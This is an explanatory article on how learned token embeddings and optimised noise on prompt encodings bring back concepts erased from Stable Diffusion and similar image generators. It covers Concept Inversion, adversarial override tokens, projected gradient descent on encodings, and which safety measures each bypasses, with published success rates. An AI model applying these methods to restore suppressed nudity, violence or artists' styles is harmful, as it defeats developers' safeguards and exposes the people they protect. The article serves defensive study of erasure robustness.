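# Attacks on diffusion models through learned token embeddings and sentence-level noise

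## How does a prompt steer a diffusion model, and where do safety measures act?

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that make pictures from written descriptions. The model starts with random noise and removes it over a few dozen steps, and the description steers what appears. Safety researchers usually test Stable Diffusion, which CompVis, Stability AI and LAION released in 2022, because its makers published the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a network behaves) for anyone to download.

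Text-to-image diffusion models learn from billions of captioned images collected from the web, including nudity, violence and the work of living painters. To keep some of this out of the results, developers can use *concept erasure*, which changes a trained model, or how it is run, so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. Typed requests for the concept then mostly fail in the resulting *erased model*. However, software converts the prompt into numbers before it reaches the network that generates the image, and an attacker who can set those numbers directly has far more options than someone who can only type a prompt.

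Where such an attacker gets in is easiest to see by following one harmless prompt, "a photo of a church", through Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### From words to numbers

A tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. It also adds a start marker and an end marker, then pads the sequence to 77 positions. In a worked example by the blogger ofer1992, the start marker is number 49406 and the end marker is 49407, which is also used as padding. The church prompt gives five tokens, one for each word, so its sequence contains five words, two markers and 70 positions of padding.

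The software then uses each number to look up a row in a table. That row is the *token embedding*, a vector of 768 numbers. At this stage "church" gets the same 768 numbers in every prompt. The software combines these vectors with others that mark position and passes the result into the layers of the text encoder (Du, Liu and Zhou, 2025, *Misalignment Attack on Text-to-Image Models via Text Embedding Optimization and Inversion*).

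The text encoder here is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Its twelve transformer layers mix information between positions, so the output vector at the position of "church" also reflects the words before it. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, visualised the attention inside this encoder and found that the end marker stays connected to every token of the prompt through all the layers, so its output vector reflects the meaning of the whole prompt.

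The last layer outputs the *prompt encoding*, which consists of 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers in all. Encoders of this type can also produce a single pooled vector that summarises the whole sentence. Papers call both of these "text embeddings", so they are easy to confuse. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses only the per-position vectors. Du and colleagues note that image editors built on GANs, an older family of image generators, typically use the pooled vector, and some newer diffusion models, such as FLUX, take both.

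### From numbers to a picture

Stable Diffusion generates images in a compressed space, a design introduced by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder compresses images into smaller arrays called latents, the diffusion process runs on these latents, and a decoder turns the final one back into pixels. The latent for a 512 × 512 colour image measures 64 × 64 × 4, which is 48 times fewer numbers than the image's pixel values.

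At each step, the *denoiser* takes the current noisy latent, the step number and the prompt encoding, and estimates the noise in the latent. A scheduling algorithm uses the estimate to compute a slightly cleaner latent, and the loop repeats. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that processes an image at several resolutions. It has 860 million weights, about seven times as many as the text encoder, based on the counts in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* notebook.

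The prompt encoding enters the denoiser through *cross-attention* layers. Each of them computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,c, \quad V = W_V\,c.$$

Here $c$ is the prompt encoding, $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's internal representation of the noisy latent, $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, used for scaling, and the three $W$ matrices contain learned weights. Each image location produces a query (a row of $Q$), and each of the 77 positions in the prompt encoding produces a key and a value. For each location, the softmax converts the match between its query and the keys into weights that sum to one, and the location receives the average of the values under those weights. An image patch where a steeple is forming might draw heavily on the position of "church" and hardly at all on that of "of".

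Training teaches the denoiser to estimate noise. In the notation of this pipeline, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\,\right], \qquad z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

For a training example such as a photograph of a church with its caption, $z$ is the latent of the photograph and $c$ is the encoding of the caption. The training program draws a random step $t$ and random noise $\epsilon$, then blends the latent and the noise into $z_t$ in proportions set by the constant $\alpha_t$. The denoiser, with weights $\theta$, returns its estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$. The double bars with the exponent denote the squared distance between the true noise and the estimate, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over many images, captions, steps and noise samples. Because a caption that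 fits the image helps the denoiser estimate the noise, the denoiser learns to associate encodings with visual content.

Rombach and colleagues used this loss to train their text encoder and denoiser together. Stable Diffusion's developers instead used a pretrained CLIP text encoder and kept it fixed, according to CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 1* model card, so training changed only the denoiser's weights. The same loss can also be used to adjust $c$ while $\theta$ stays fixed. Lowering the loss on photographs of churches in this way produces a $c$ that helps this particular denoiser reconstruct churches well, whether or not any sentence encodes to it.

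One more ingredient strengthens the prompt's influence. In *classifier-free guidance*, a method from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the developers blank out the text for a random share of training examples (10% for version 1.4, according to a copy of the project's README on GitLink), so that one network learns to denoise both with and without a prompt. During generation the software asks for both estimates and extrapolates from one through the other:

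$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big].$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale, typically 7.5. Raising $s$ makes images match the prompt more closely and vary less. The extrapolation amplifies any difference $c$ makes, even when $c$ did not come from text.

### Two ways in

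Continuous attacks enter this path at one of two points, on either side of the text encoder's layers.

An attacker can add a row to the lookup table that comes before the encoder's layers. The new row, a *learned token embedding*, is a vector found by optimisation that need not correspond to any word. *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to register the vector as a new token and put that token in the prompt where the name of the erased concept would have been. The attacker controls the vector's 768 numbers, and the encoder's layers still process them along with the rest of the prompt.

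An attacker can also alter the prompt encoding itself, after the text encoder's layers have produced it. *Sentence-level noise* is an optimised perturbation of the entire encoding. It can change up to 59,136 numbers, which pass to cross-attention without further text processing. In the code of Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, the denoiser receives the prompt encoding as an ordinary array of numbers and will run with any array of the right shape.

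### Safety measures along the path

Developers can provide some protection by filtering the training data, but retraining a large model is expensive and the results of filtering are hard to predict, so most proposed safety measures act on a finished model. These measures act at five points along the church prompt's route, and a measure's position determines which attacks have to pass through it.

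| Measure | Where it acts | Learned token embedding | Sentence-level noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Usually the typed text | Goes around it | Goes around it |
| Modified text encoder | The encoder's layers | Passes through it | Enters after it |
| Modified denoiser | The U-Net's weights | Passes through it | Passes through it |
| Safety guidance | The noise estimate at each step | Passes through it | Passes through it |
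| Image checker | The finished image | Passes through it | Passes through it |

Prompt filters block requests by keyword or with a text classifier, and OpenAI and Microsoft both sell moderation tools that can do this. One variant, GuardT2I, acts slightly later in the process. It uses a language model to turn the prompt encoding back into readable text and checks that text for unsafe intent, so an altered encoding could in principle trigger it.

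Some safety measures leave the denoiser unchanged and retrain the CLIP text encoder so that an unwanted phrase encodes to something harmless. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, identify portability as the strength of this approach, since one retrained encoder can serve every model that relies on CLIP. The retraining requires a large and carefully curated set of examples, and it cannot counter sentence-level noise added after encoding.

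Most erasure research changes the denoiser, and two methods recur throughout it. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, retrains the denoiser so that, given the name of the concept, it steers away from the concept instead of towards it. The method needs no images, because a frozen copy of the original model supplies the training target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives that target as

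$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ marks the frozen weights, $c$ encodes the concept's name and $\eta$ sets the strength. It is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed, built permanently into the weights. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts tied to particular prompts, such as a painter's style; ESD-u changes the other layers, for concepts that should disappear more generally.

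Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, involves no training at all: it solves an equation for new matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ that send the erased concept's vectors to the keys and values of a substitute. The objective is

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^{*}\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\rVert^2,$$

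with $E$ the concepts to erase, $c_i^{*}$ their substitutes (for a painter's name, simply "art") and $P$ the concepts to preserve. Because both sums are quadratic in $W$, the best $W$ has an exact formula, and the edit takes less than a minute. It also scales, up to a point. After erasing 100 artists the team measured an FID of 15.09, against 14.49 for the original model, and a CLIP score of 30.08 against 31.32. (FID is an automatic measure of image quality where lower is better; CLIP score rates the agreement between image and prompt, and higher is better. Both are rough.) At 500 artists the model was badly damaged, with an FID of 72.40 and a CLIP score of 21.06.

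ESD's objective refers to the encoding of the concept's name, and UCE's refers to the vectors on its two lists. Neither contains a term for the many other arrays that the denoiser will accept, so how far the suppression spreads beyond the named inputs has to be found by experiment. In the abstract of the conference version of the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their removal "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Within months, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) reported that Concept Inversion, an attack with a learned token embedding, could bring back concepts that ESD and UCE had erased.

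Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the weights as they are and intervenes while the image forms. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, add to each step another noise estimate, this time for a text that lists unwanted themes such as violence and nudity, and push the image away from it:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma\big], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big].$$

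Here $c_p$ is the encoding of the user's prompt and $c_S$ is the encoding of the list of themes. The factor $\mu$ applies to each number in the latent separately. It is zero wherever the prompt's estimate exceeds the unsafe estimate by at least a set threshold, so a photo of a church should come out nearly unchanged. The correction is off during a warm-up period covering the first steps, which keeps the overall composition intact.

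The image checker, a classifier that inspects the finished picture, acts last. The checker that accompanies Stable Diffusion returns a black image when it detects unsafe content. Qi and colleagues write that version 1.4 came without any built-in safety measures, yet the CompVis *stable-diffusion-v1-4* repository contains a folder for a safety checker. Both descriptions are correct if "built-in" refers to the image generator's own weights. The checker is a separate component, and anyone who runs the software can leave it out. Schramowski and colleagues tried the image generator on the website lexica.art with examples that they knew the checker would withhold, and the site produced the images, apparently without restriction.

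### Three levels of access

How much any of this matters depends on what the attacker can touch.

With full weights, everything is open. This is the situation of anyone who downloads a published model, and also of an insider or a thief at a company that keeps its model private; Chen and colleagues cite all of these as reasons to test under *white-box* conditions, meaning with access to weights and gradients. Gradients are what make the attacks efficient, since they tell the attacker which way to nudge each number to lower the loss. Filters, safety guidance and checkers offer little here, because the attacker can delete them, and a modified CLIP encoder can be swapped for the public original. That leaves erasure in the denoiser as the only measure in the table with a chance of holding, and it is why researchers aim their attacks at it. (Somebody who merely wanted the erased concept from Stable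 Diffusion 1.4 could download the unerased version. The experiments stand in for a case with higher stakes, in which a developer publishes only an erased model.)

An intermediate level of access lets the user submit vectors without seeing the weights. A hosted service would provide this if it accepted precomputed prompt encodings or let customers upload learned token embeddings, which hobbyists share to add a character or a style. Without gradients, the attacker would have to prepare the vectors on a similar model and hope they work on the target model, or search by trial and error. The operator still controls the checker and the guidance, but a filter on typed text does not check the submitted vectors.

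Usually, users can submit only typed text, either through a prompt box on a website or app or through a programming interface that accepts only strings. The operator's server runs the tokeniser and the lookup table, so users can reach only the encodings that some sequence of vocabulary entries produces. A learned token embedding has no entry in that vocabulary. If a user types the label that an attacker gave it, the tokeniser breaks the label into ordinary pieces, and the server looks up their ordinary vectors. Users cannot add sentence-level noise either, because the prompt encoding exists only in the server's memory. A typed-text service therefore exposes neither entry point, even if its erasure is fragile. It remains open to *discrete prompt attacks*, which search for typeable text with a similar effect.

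## How can a learned token embedding bring back an erased concept?

The method behind these attacks began as a tool for personalising image generators. Someone who wants pictures of a particular village church, in snow or in watercolour, cannot get them by typing a description, because no ordinary words single out that building. In *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022), Rinon Gal and colleagues proposed *Textual Inversion*, which leaves the model unchanged and learns a new word for the building from a few photographs. In the abstract of the conference version, Gal and colleagues (2023) report that three to five images are enough and that a single vector can capture a distinctive object or style.

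### Learning a new word

The user adds a placeholder token to the vocabulary, gives it a starting vector $v$, and writes it into a plain prompt such as "a photo of [placeholder]". The encoding of that prompt now depends on $v$, so call it $c(v)$. Textual Inversion looks for

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_{z,t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v))\rVert_2^2\,\right].$$

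This is the denoiser's training loss again, but now the weights $\theta$ stay fixed and only $v$ varies.

In each round of the search, the program adds noise to an example photograph, as in training, and measures the denoiser's squared error when given the encoding $c(v)$. It traces the error back through the denoiser and the text encoder to $v$, then adjusts $v$ slightly to reduce the error. As $v$ improves, $c(v)$ steers the denoiser towards the church in the photographs.

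The denoiser's weights, the encoder's layers, the autoencoder and the vectors of all existing words stay the same, so the model responds as before to any prompt without the placeholder. The encoder processes the placeholder like any other token, so the user can write it into new sentences, for example to generate the same church in a snowstorm.

### Running the search on an erased model

The search needs some example images and a working denoiser, which an erased model still has. Minh Pham and colleagues, at New York University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, used this in Concept Inversion, the attack in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They suspected that erasure methods were in effect filtering inputs. Developers had tested their methods on the concept's name and related prompts, and a model could pass those tests while responding to other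 inputs much as it had before erasure.

UCE illustrates how this could happen. It edits the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ so that "church" produces the keys and values of a substitute. To get round the edit, an attacker needs some other encoding $c'$ with

$$W_K^{\text{new}} c' \approx W_K^{\text{old}} c_{\text{church}}, \qquad W_V^{\text{new}} c' \approx W_V^{\text{old}} c_{\text{church}}$$

in all the cross-attention layers at once. An exact match may not exist, but a rough one can be good enough, and the search can find it without access to the old matrices. The example photographs supply the target instead.

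Pham and colleagues assume that the attacker has the erased model's weights and components, knows which erasure method the developer used, can collect example images (from an image search engine, say) and has a moderate amount of computing power. They also assume that the attacker cannot change the weights. Without this restriction the task would be trivial, since anyone with enough example images could retrain the model on them. The restriction is unrealistic, because a person who holds the weights can change them, but it narrows the question to whether the model, exactly as its developer released it, can still produce the concept.

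The search needed only modest computing power, even in 2023. It used six example images for a painter's style and 30 for an object, and ran for 1,000 rounds on a single A100, a data-centre chip.

They tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which to their knowledge was every one available by 19 September 2023. Five of these change the model's weights. ESD and UCE are two of them, and the other three work as follows:

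- Selective Amnesia trains the model to respond to the concept's name with substitute images, and penalises changes to weights that matter for other content.
- Forget-Me-Not trains the cross-attention layers to put less weight on the concept's tokens.
- Ablating Concepts trains the denoiser to treat the concept's name as if it were a broader or similar concept.

The remaining methods, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), leave the weights alone and change the guidance during generation.

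Standard Textual Inversion was all the team needed against the five methods that change weights. It failed against the two guidance methods, and the formula for Negative Prompt suggests why. Negative Prompt takes classifier-free guidance and puts the estimate for the erased concept $e$ where the estimate for the empty prompt would normally go:

$$\tilde\epsilon_{\text{NP}} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, e) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, e)\big].$$

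The loss in Textual Inversion uses the denoiser's raw estimate and does not include this formula, so the learned vector tends to act much like the word "church". The terms in the bracket then nearly cancel, as they do when somebody types the word, and the guidance loses most of its effect.

Pham and colleagues changed the objective so that the guided estimate under Negative Prompt would match what ordinary guidance gives for the concept. Leaving out $z_t$ and $t$ for brevity, the new objective is

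$$\min_v \mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \big(\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) + s[\epsilon_\theta(e) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)]\big) - \big(\epsilon_\theta(e) + s[\epsilon_\theta(c(v)) - \epsilon_\theta(e)]\big) \Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Setting the difference to zero and rearranging gives

$$\epsilon_\theta(c(v)) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) = \left(2 - \tfrac{1}{s}\right)\big[\epsilon_\theta(e) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big].$$

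At the usual guidance scale of 7.5, the learned token has to move the noise estimate about 1.87 times as far from the empty prompt's estimate as the word "church" does, so that a church still appears after the subtraction.

SLD required a further workaround because its correction at each step depends on the corrections at earlier steps, so an exact gradient would mean keeping all of them in memory. The team instead computed the corrections for only a sample of evenly spaced steps. SLD-Max, the strongest of SLD's four settings, resisted the attack better than any other method in the study, but it can also change the content of an image entirely.

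The results on the two guidance methods matter less than the rest, since an attacker with white-box access can simply switch the guidance off.

### What the attack recovered in 2023

For objects, Pham and colleagues used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes such as church, golf ball and garbage truck. They erased a class, generated 500 images from a prompt such as "A photo of a church", and had a ResNet-50 (a standard image classifier) pick the most likely label for each image. Then they did the same with the learned token in place of the class name. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier assigned to the erased class.

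| Method | Church, typed name | Church, learned token | Ten-class average, typed name | Ten-class average, learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79.6 | – | 77.9 | – |
| ESD | 0.8 | 87.4 | 0.2 | 60.1 |
| UCE | 10.0 | 82.2 | 2.9 | 59.4 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.4 | 72.6 | 0.04 | 45.5 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 44.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 56.2 | 65.6 | 10.6 | 40.3 |
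| Negative Prompt | 25.4 | 78.4 | 28.6 | 76.2 |
| SLD (medium) | 20.6 | 72.0 | 23.0 | 79.5 |

On the models with changed weights, typing a concept's name mostly failed to produce the concept, so the erasure worked in the way its developers had tested. The learned tokens restored average accuracy to between half and four-fifths of the original model's.

The attack's success varied widely between classes. Under Forget-Me-Not it averaged 44.6%, but it failed completely on church and English springer (a breed of dog), reached only 0.2% on chain saw, and reached between 59.0% and 93.4% on six other classes. UCE resisted the attack fairly well on golf ball, where the learned token reached 18.6% against the original model's 96.2%, and on tench (a fish), at 20.6% against 79.6%. On cassette player, the attack's 6.2% under ESD is close to a full recovery, because the original model itself scored only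 6.4%. Selective Amnesia had barely erased church even before the attack.

Concept Inversion fully circumvents erasure in many individual cases, including church under ESD, but Pham and colleagues' class-by-class results don't support their conclusion that it can fully circumvent all seven methods.

The zero for church under Forget-Me-Not could reflect either a thorough erasure or a model that no longer generates images properly, and without a quality score for this model, it is hard to tell which. Forget-Me-Not's published training scripts covered only the erasure of people's likenesses, so Pham and colleagues adjusted the training themselves until the erasure seemed to work. They also report that, in the handful of cases where their attack struggled, the erased model could produce poor images even for unrelated prompts.

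Some accuracy scores are higher than the original model's, such as 87.4% against 79.6% for church under ESD. The example images probably explain this, since they may show the object more plainly than the original model's typical output. Whatever the cause, accuracy does not measure how much of the concept survived erasure.

Results for other kinds of concept followed the same pattern. For two film actors, a celebrity detector's average accuracy across the seven methods rose from 8.15% to 67.13%, compared with 90.9% for the original model. For nudity, the team put the learned token in front of each of the 4,703 prompts in a standard test set and counted exposed body parts with a detector. The average count rose from 26.21 to 170.93, compared with 99.75 for the original model. But many of those prompts don't explicitly mention nudity, and the token adds an explicit request for it to every prompt,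 so the excess over the original model reflects the more explicit request as much as a recovered ability.

Classifiers are less reliable judges of artistic style, so the team asked 50 people to give 96 responses each. For each response, a participant saw five real works by an artist and a sixth image, then rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that the sixth image had the same style. That image could be a real work, an erased model's output for the artist's name, or an output of Concept Inversion. Images from erased models received an average rating of 1.31 when the models were given the name and 3.7 when they were given the learned token. Participants also rated the Concept Inversion images above those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Again, the token had an advantage over the name, because the search had fitted it to the artist's real works.

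The learned tokens also worked like ordinary words in a prompt. The team used CLIP to score how well each token reproduced the concept and how well it combined with descriptions of new scenes. The erased models performed about as well as the original on both measures.

One more experiment bears on what erasure had changed. The team learned a token for Van Gogh's style on an erased model, moved it to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and got Van Gogh's style there too. They read this as evidence that erasure only remaps a concept to different token embeddings. The transfer seems to fit a slightly different account better. If erasure had moved the style to a new address, there would be little reason for the same address to work in a model that nobody had edited. A vector that works in both was probably a route to the style all along, and the erasure closed the route through the painter's name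 without touching this one. (Inversion cannot conjure up just any concept: in the team's own checks, it worked much worse for concepts that were scarce in the training data or missing from it.)

### Tokens that override the rest of the prompt

Besides standing in for a missing name, a learned token can cancel the rest of the prompt. In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) found single vectors that do this in ordinary models without any erasure.

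Their search starts from a prompt such as "A photo of a cat" and appends one extra token whose vector $v$ is initially all zeros. It needs no example photographs. Instead, a group of image classifiers examines the generated picture, and the search adjusts $v$ to make them less confident that it contains a cat:

$$v \leftarrow v + r\,\delta\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\big(\nabla_v \mathcal{L}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -D(G(v)).$$

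Here $G(v)$ is the generated image, $D$ is the classifiers' summed confidence that the cat is present, and $\delta$ is the step size. The function $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, so every number in $v$ moves up or down by the same amount. The random factor $r$, between 0 and 1, helps the search escape dead ends. Because classifiers are easy to fool, an early version of the search mostly produced images that contained the object but confused the classifiers, so the team added a classifier trained on outlines alone and had three people check the results.

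(The notation in the paper makes $v$ part of the text encoder's output, yet the authors compare it with word embeddings, so the exact point of entry is unclear. It has the size of one token in any case.)

Liu and colleagues counted a search as successful if more than 80 of 100 images, each generated from fresh random noise, lacked the object the prompt asked for. By human judgement, 87.5% of searches succeeded on Stable Diffusion 2.1. On two other text-to-image models, DeepFloyd and GLIDE, 84.2% and 88.0% succeeded. Randomly chosen vectors never succeeded on Stable Diffusion or DeepFloyd.

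In one example, adding the extra token to "A photo of a cat" produced a photo of a car every time. Adding the word "car" to the end of the prompt instead usually produces a picture with both a cat and a car. Yet the prompt with the extra token was still closer in CLIP similarity to the original prompt (0.742) than to "A photo of a car" (0.546). A safety check that compares prompts by CLIP similarity could easily miss such a token.

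Some of these vectors were universal. The same token overrode prompts with different objects and sentence structures, and left only its own target in the picture. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with examples; the success rates above are for removing an object, not for universality. They also found such tokens for unsafe content, including weapons and blood. They attribute the tokens' effect to the models' language representations, which give too much weight to the last word of a prompt and to its nouns, so one well-chosen vector at the end has a great deal of influence.

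Once an attacker can add a vector to a prompt, the visible part of the prompt is a poor guide to the picture an erased model will produce. The weakness does not seem to come from erasure alone, since vectors that match no word could already steer these models strongly before anyone tried to remove concepts from them.

### How later erased models fare

The seven methods from 2023 are now used mostly as baselines for newer ones. After attacks got past the first erasure methods, researchers began building attacks into the erasure process itself. *TINA+* (2026) cites RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO as examples in its literature review.

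Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, ran Concept Inversion against nine erasure methods, again on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives their attack success rates (ASR), the percentage of attempts in which a classifier detected the erased concept in the image.

| Method | Van Gogh, typed name | Van Gogh, learned token | Garbage truck, typed name | Garbage truck, learned token |
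|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.97 | 65.50 | 96.20 | 97.14 |
| ESD | 2.21 | 27.20 | 3.20 | 93.81 |
| Ablating Concepts | 10.26 | 55.60 | 0.00 | 92.72 |
| UCE | 65.02 | 76.60 | 0.00 | 92.10 |
| RACE | 0.00 | 95.50 | 0.00 | 92.70 |
| RECE | 17.90 | 55.30 | 0.00 | 92.74 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.00 | 54.88 | 0.00 | 91.32 |
| AdaVD | 5.00 | 74.80 | 0.00 | 95.46 |
| STEREO | 0.00 | 16.89 | 0.00 | 9.76 |
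| PARSE | 0.00 | 6.02 | 0.00 | 8.58 |

For the concept "garbage truck", seven of the nine methods almost always suppressed the concept when the prompt used its name, but almost never when it used the learned token. These seven include RACE, RECE and AdvUnlearn, which their developers designed to be robust. Only STEREO and PARSE kept the attack's success rate below 20% on both concepts. During erasure, both methods search for triggers that revive the concept, then suppress the ones they find.

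The Van Gogh results are less consistent. ESD, one of the oldest methods in the table, did better than every other method except STEREO and PARSE. Three erased models scored higher under attack than the original model did with a learned token. This is probably because the search does not find an equally good vector every time or because the style classifier makes mistakes, not because erasure made the models better at imitating Van Gogh.

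PARSE's results also call for caution because Saha and colleagues both developed the method and ran the tests. For textual inversion attacks, they report a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) 2,500 times smaller than the one Pham and colleagues used, with the same number of rounds. If that setting applies to the results above, a more aggressive search might get further against STEREO and PARSE. Comparisons within one table are safer than comparisons between papers. For ESD and garbage truck, Pham and colleagues measured 57.0% and Saha and colleagues 93.81%, though the original model also scored higher in the later study.

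*VisualErase* (2026), which proposes a new defence, criticises even the robust methods for basing their protection on prompts or embeddings associated with the concept. But the results for STEREO and PARSE show that such protection can work against Concept Inversion, at least for two concepts and one version of the attack.

Not every new defence is tested against learned embeddings. The benchmark *M-ErasureBench* (2025) includes them, but *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Concept Inversion among the known threats and bases its main results on three attacks that search for prompts. The choice of attack can greatly change how well a defence appears to work. When Saha and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn's model, UnlearnDiffAtk, which also searches for prompts, recovered the garbage truck in 2.03% of attempts, while a learned token recovered it in 91.32%.

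## How does noise added to a whole encoded prompt work?

Unlike a learned token embedding, sentence-level noise is added to the text encoder's output. The attacker runs an ordinary prompt, such as "a photo of a church", through the text encoder to get the prompt encoding $c$, then adds an array $d$ of the same shape. The denoiser receives $c + d$ instead of $c$. The attacker optimises $d$, rather than drawing it at random, so that the erased model, given $c + d$, correctly predicts the noise in images that show the erased concept.

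The search uses the Textual Inversion loss, but it adjusts the noise $d$ in $c + d$ instead of the token vector $v$ in $c(v)$.

"Sentence-level noise" is not a standard name. Many papers refer to perturbing a text embedding: *R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) calls $c + d$ a "perturbed text embedding", and *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "prompt embedding attacks". Similar terms can also refer to something else. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2024) inserts "noise embeddings" among the token embeddings, before the encoder's layers, and converts them into real vocabulary entries at the end of the search, which makes it a discrete prompt attack. The safest way to tell what a paper means is to check whether the perturbation enters before or after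 the text encoder.

### The objective and its bound

Researchers often limit how far the noise can move the encoding. With such a bound $b$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\lVert d\rVert_\infty \le b} \; \mathbb{E}_{z,t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c + d)\rVert_2^2\,\right],$$

where $z$ is the latent of an image that shows the concept and $\theta$ are the erased model's weights, which stay fixed. The condition $\lVert d\rVert_\infty \le b$ means that no single number in $d$ may be larger than $b$ or smaller than $-b$.

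The usual way to solve this is *projected gradient descent*. The program starts with random values of $d$ inside the limits. It then uses the gradient of the loss to move every number in $d$ by the same small amount, up or down, whichever lowers the loss. If a number has gone past a limit, the program sets it back to that limit (the "projection"). It then repeats these two steps.

Kim and colleagues set the step size to a quarter of the bound, so a number can move from $-b$ to $b$ in eight steps. Ten steps are therefore enough to reach any permitted $d$, though the search may not find the best one.

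### A toy case with two numbers

Suppose an encoding $c$ has only two numbers, and the concept's strength in the picture is the weighted sum $w \cdot c$. The original model has weights $w = (0.9, 0.3)$, and the concept's name encodes to $c = (1, 0)$, so the strength is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.9$.

A developer erases the concept by changing the weights to $(0, 0.3)$. The second weight is still there, but it doesn't affect the strength at $c$ because the second number in $c$ is zero. The strength at $c$ therefore falls to zero, and anyone who tests the model with the concept's name will conclude that the erasure worked.

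An attacker who can add noise of at most 0.5 to each number can raise the second number from 0 to 0.5. This restores a strength of $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, a sixth of the original. Without a bound, the attacker can submit $(0, 3)$ and restore the full strength of $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$.

The bound seems severe here only because there are so few numbers. If the erased model had six leftover weights of 0.3, noise of 0.5 on each of the six numbers would restore $6 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. A real prompt encoding has 59,136 numbers, so tiny changes to many of them can add up to a large effect.

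A real denoiser is more complex than the toy's weighted sum, and it runs dozens of times for each picture, so the effect of a change can grow or fade along the way. The toy also leaves out image quality. An input such as $(0, 3)$ is far from anything the prompt produced, and a real model might produce a distorted picture from it. The toy has a leftover weight by construction, but only experiments can show whether a real erased model has anything similar.

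### One denoising step is enough to find useful noise

Concept Inversion, the learned-token attack, ran for 1,000 rounds and used steps from the whole denoising process. Kim and colleagues wanted an attack that needed little enough compute to run repeatedly while training a defence, so they asked whether a single denoising step would be enough.

They had a reason to expect that it might. Earlier researchers had found that a diffusion model can classify images, although nobody trained it for this. The program adds noise to an image, has the denoiser estimate that noise under each candidate caption $c_i$, and picks the caption with the smallest total error:

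$$\arg\min_{c_i} \sum_t \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_i)\rVert_2^2.$$

This works even when the sum contains only one step $t$. If the error at one step is enough to distinguish a church from a golf ball, it might also be enough to guide an encoding towards "church".

In Kim and colleagues' test, the erased model starts from pure noise at step 1,000 and denoises under the ordinary encoding $c$ down to a chosen step, such as 500. Projected gradient descent finds the prompt noise $d$ at that step, and the model completes the picture under $c + d$. They tried this on models from which ESD had erased nudity, Van Gogh's style or churches, and in each case prompt noise found at a single step could bring the concept back.

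RACE, the defence that uses this attack, takes 2,000 training updates to erase an object. At ten attack steps per update, that is 20,000 steps, whereas a 1,000-round search at every update would take two million. The attack also needs no photographs during training, because the program makes its own noisy latents by partly denoising random noise with the concept's name as the prompt.

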